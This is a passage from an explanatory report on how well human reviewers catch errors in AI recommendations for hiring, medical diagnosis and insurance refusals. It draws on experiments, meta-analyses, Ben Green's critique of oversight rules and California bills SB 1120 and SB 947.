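| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
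| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. Even some who rated the AI's recommendations as poor quality made very different choices after seeing them. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

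The design made it easy to follow the AI because the four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using its recommendation as a tiebreaker. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and some paid little attention. They chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds (15%), and the researchers excluded those rounds. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might read more carefully.

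But more careful reading would not necessarily solve the problem. Choosing two white candidates and one Black candidate from four equally qualified people is not a visible mistake. The bias appears only across many shortlists, and a reviewer sees one at a time. A bias audit like New York City's can find this kind of error much more easily than a person who reviews each decision.

### What the combined results show

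Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare experiments that used different scores. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

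The same researchers had found this pattern in their 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI where the AI outperformed people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while people and AI creating content together tended to gain.

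The newer analysis has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The results also varied greatly, so the average is weak evidence about any one workplace.

Still, the two analyses agree, even though they cover almost entirely different studies. They support using AI to help people decide more than they support the assumption that adding a person to a good AI system makes its decisions more accurate. A reviewer helps most when they have information the software lacks, for example that the conveyor belt was broken.

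### Ways to improve review

Warning reviewers which AI recommendations may be wrong seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating in a traffic-light color, produced by three AI models from different families. This group scored significantly higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

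The warnings let physicians concentrate on suspicious cases, but they help only if the checking models detect the first model's errors. If all the models make the same mistake, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be as persuasive as the misleading citations in the CORA study. Wu and colleagues' tests of AI models checking each other support using models from different developers. Mixed teams did better than models reviewing their own work or that of another model from the same developer, though the gains depended on a strong final reviewer.

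Another approach is to make reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Having their own answer to compare with CORA's may explain why physicians in the CORA study kept so many of their correct answers when CORA's sources looked weak, but the study had no group that saw CORA's answer first. The physicians also kept their own wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them. Everett and colleagues found that AI helped whether it gave the first or second opinion, so the order may matter less than supporters of this approach hope.

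Judging first also takes time. An insurer's physician who had to reach a conclusion from the full record before seeing the software's recommendation would do nearly as much work as in a review without software. The insurer would gain a second opinion but save little money.

The evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they have been trained in it. But the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. In the hiring experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before they screened candidates. The university reported a 13% drop in bias, but the paper found no statistically significant difference in any of the individual comparisons behind that figure.

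The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is also mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments where the AI explained its answers. But *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. An explanation can make reviewers more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

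Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This finding is only a correlation, and the experiments did not test the division in SB 1120, where approvals can be automatic but a human must make any refusal.

#### Planted errors and lighter workloads

An employer or insurer could mix files with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work, as airport security services do with images of fake weapons. This would measure *c* directly and might keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often. No published trial appears to have tested the idea in routine review of AI decisions.

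The insurer would need a fair number of files to measure *c*. If a reviewer caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *c* would be 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. Pooling results across a team would narrow the range. The insurer would also have to keep the planted errors from reaching patients and recheck some of the reviewers' reversals to measure *f*.

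A lighter workload is the most obvious improvement, but no good trial has tested it. None of the experiments above randomly gave some reviewers more files than others. Such a trial would be useful because the number of colonoscopies in Poland also increased, and nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the AI and how much from the extra work.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that many human-review requirements do more harm than good. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, so the policies legitimize flawed tools without fixing them.

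Suppose an agency wants to use software that is known to refuse some valid claims. When critics object, the agency satisfies them by promising that a human will make every final decision, then adopts the software without improving it. When the software wrongly refuses a claim, the agency can blame the employee who approved the refusal. Without the promise, the agency might have had to fix the software or give it up. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI developers who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance without explaining what that person does.

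Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green wrote about government, but the first step could also apply to a health insurer. The insurer would give its reviewers files with known answers, including some where the software was wrong, and report how many errors the reviewers caught. SB 1120 requires plans to review their software's performance, but it does not require them to test their reviewers.

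The experiments strongly support Green's claim that people miss AI errors. They give less support to keeping AI out until someone proves that oversight works, because the usual alternative is people working alone, who tend to do worse than people with AI. Wu and colleagues make this point about medicine, asking "compared with what?" A fair version of Green's test would compare the whole new process with the one it replaces.

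#### Other reasons for having a human

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for reviewers besides correcting errors, including justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and being accountable. Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree with Green that simply adding a person to the process is careless, and want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines.

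Accountability means that someone has to answer for the decision. In California, the treating doctor can call the professional who denied care, which would have some value even if that professional had missed the error.

Review can also make a decision easier to contest. To challenge a refusal, a patient needs to know the reasons for it and have access to someone who can change it. A reviewer can explain the decision and change it, although one who merely approved the software's output may have no reasons to give. A right of appeal could also serve this purpose, without requiring a human to check every decision in advance.

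The third argument is deterrence. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. That incentive helps only if the person has enough time and authority to act on it. Otherwise, the reviewer becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described, and punishing them does not improve the software. Penalizing the company that chose the software and set the workload would probably deter more errors.

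These arguments are only a partial answer to Green. They are reasons to keep a human involved, but they don't justify telling patients or workers that the human will catch the software's mistakes.

### From the laboratory to insurers and employers

None of these experiments tested managers who dismiss workers or medical directors at insurers. Several differences suggest that they would catch fewer errors than the doctors in the trials.

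The clearest difference is time. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. Green made the same point about human overseers in 2025, saying "they have many cases to review" (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

The doctors in the trials also had the relevant facts and no financial reason to prefer one answer. An insurer's reviewer may see only a claim and a policy, and each refusal they overturn costs their employer money. Such a reviewer would tend to overturn fewer refusals, right or wrong, which would lower both *c* and *f* for refusals.

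Researchers who planted errors in their trials put them in 30% to 50% of cases, an unusually high rate. Reviewers in an office might go days without seeing an error. They may be less alert as a result of automation complacency, although no trial here compared common errors with rare ones.

The type of software may also matter. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and excludes simple prediction models and rule-based tools such as Cigna's PxDx. A reviewer might defer less to a code match than to a fluent paragraph with citations, but the experiments don't test that.

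Other differences could make real reviewers better at catching errors. A doctor who treats an actual patient can ask questions and is responsible for what happens next. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in a real-world trial copied AI-generated content into their notes. Notes from doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments were almost impossible to tell apart from other doctors' notes. But the trial did not measure how many AI errors the doctors caught, and some may have ignored the chatbot.

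Unlike the online participants in the hiring experiment, who each saw five invented résumés, a manager who reviews a dismissal may know the worker and the warehouse. The manager could therefore be a much better check on the software than the experiment suggests. But a manager who knows the worker could also hold a grudge, and SB 947 does not guard against that.

Insurers could test their own reviewers with files they already hold from patients whose refusals went to independent medical review. An insurer could remove the outcomes, give the files to reviewers who had not seen them, and count how often their decisions matched the independent doctors' decisions, with and without the software's recommendation. The results would not apply to refusals in general, but they would show how much the recommendation changes reviewers' decisions.
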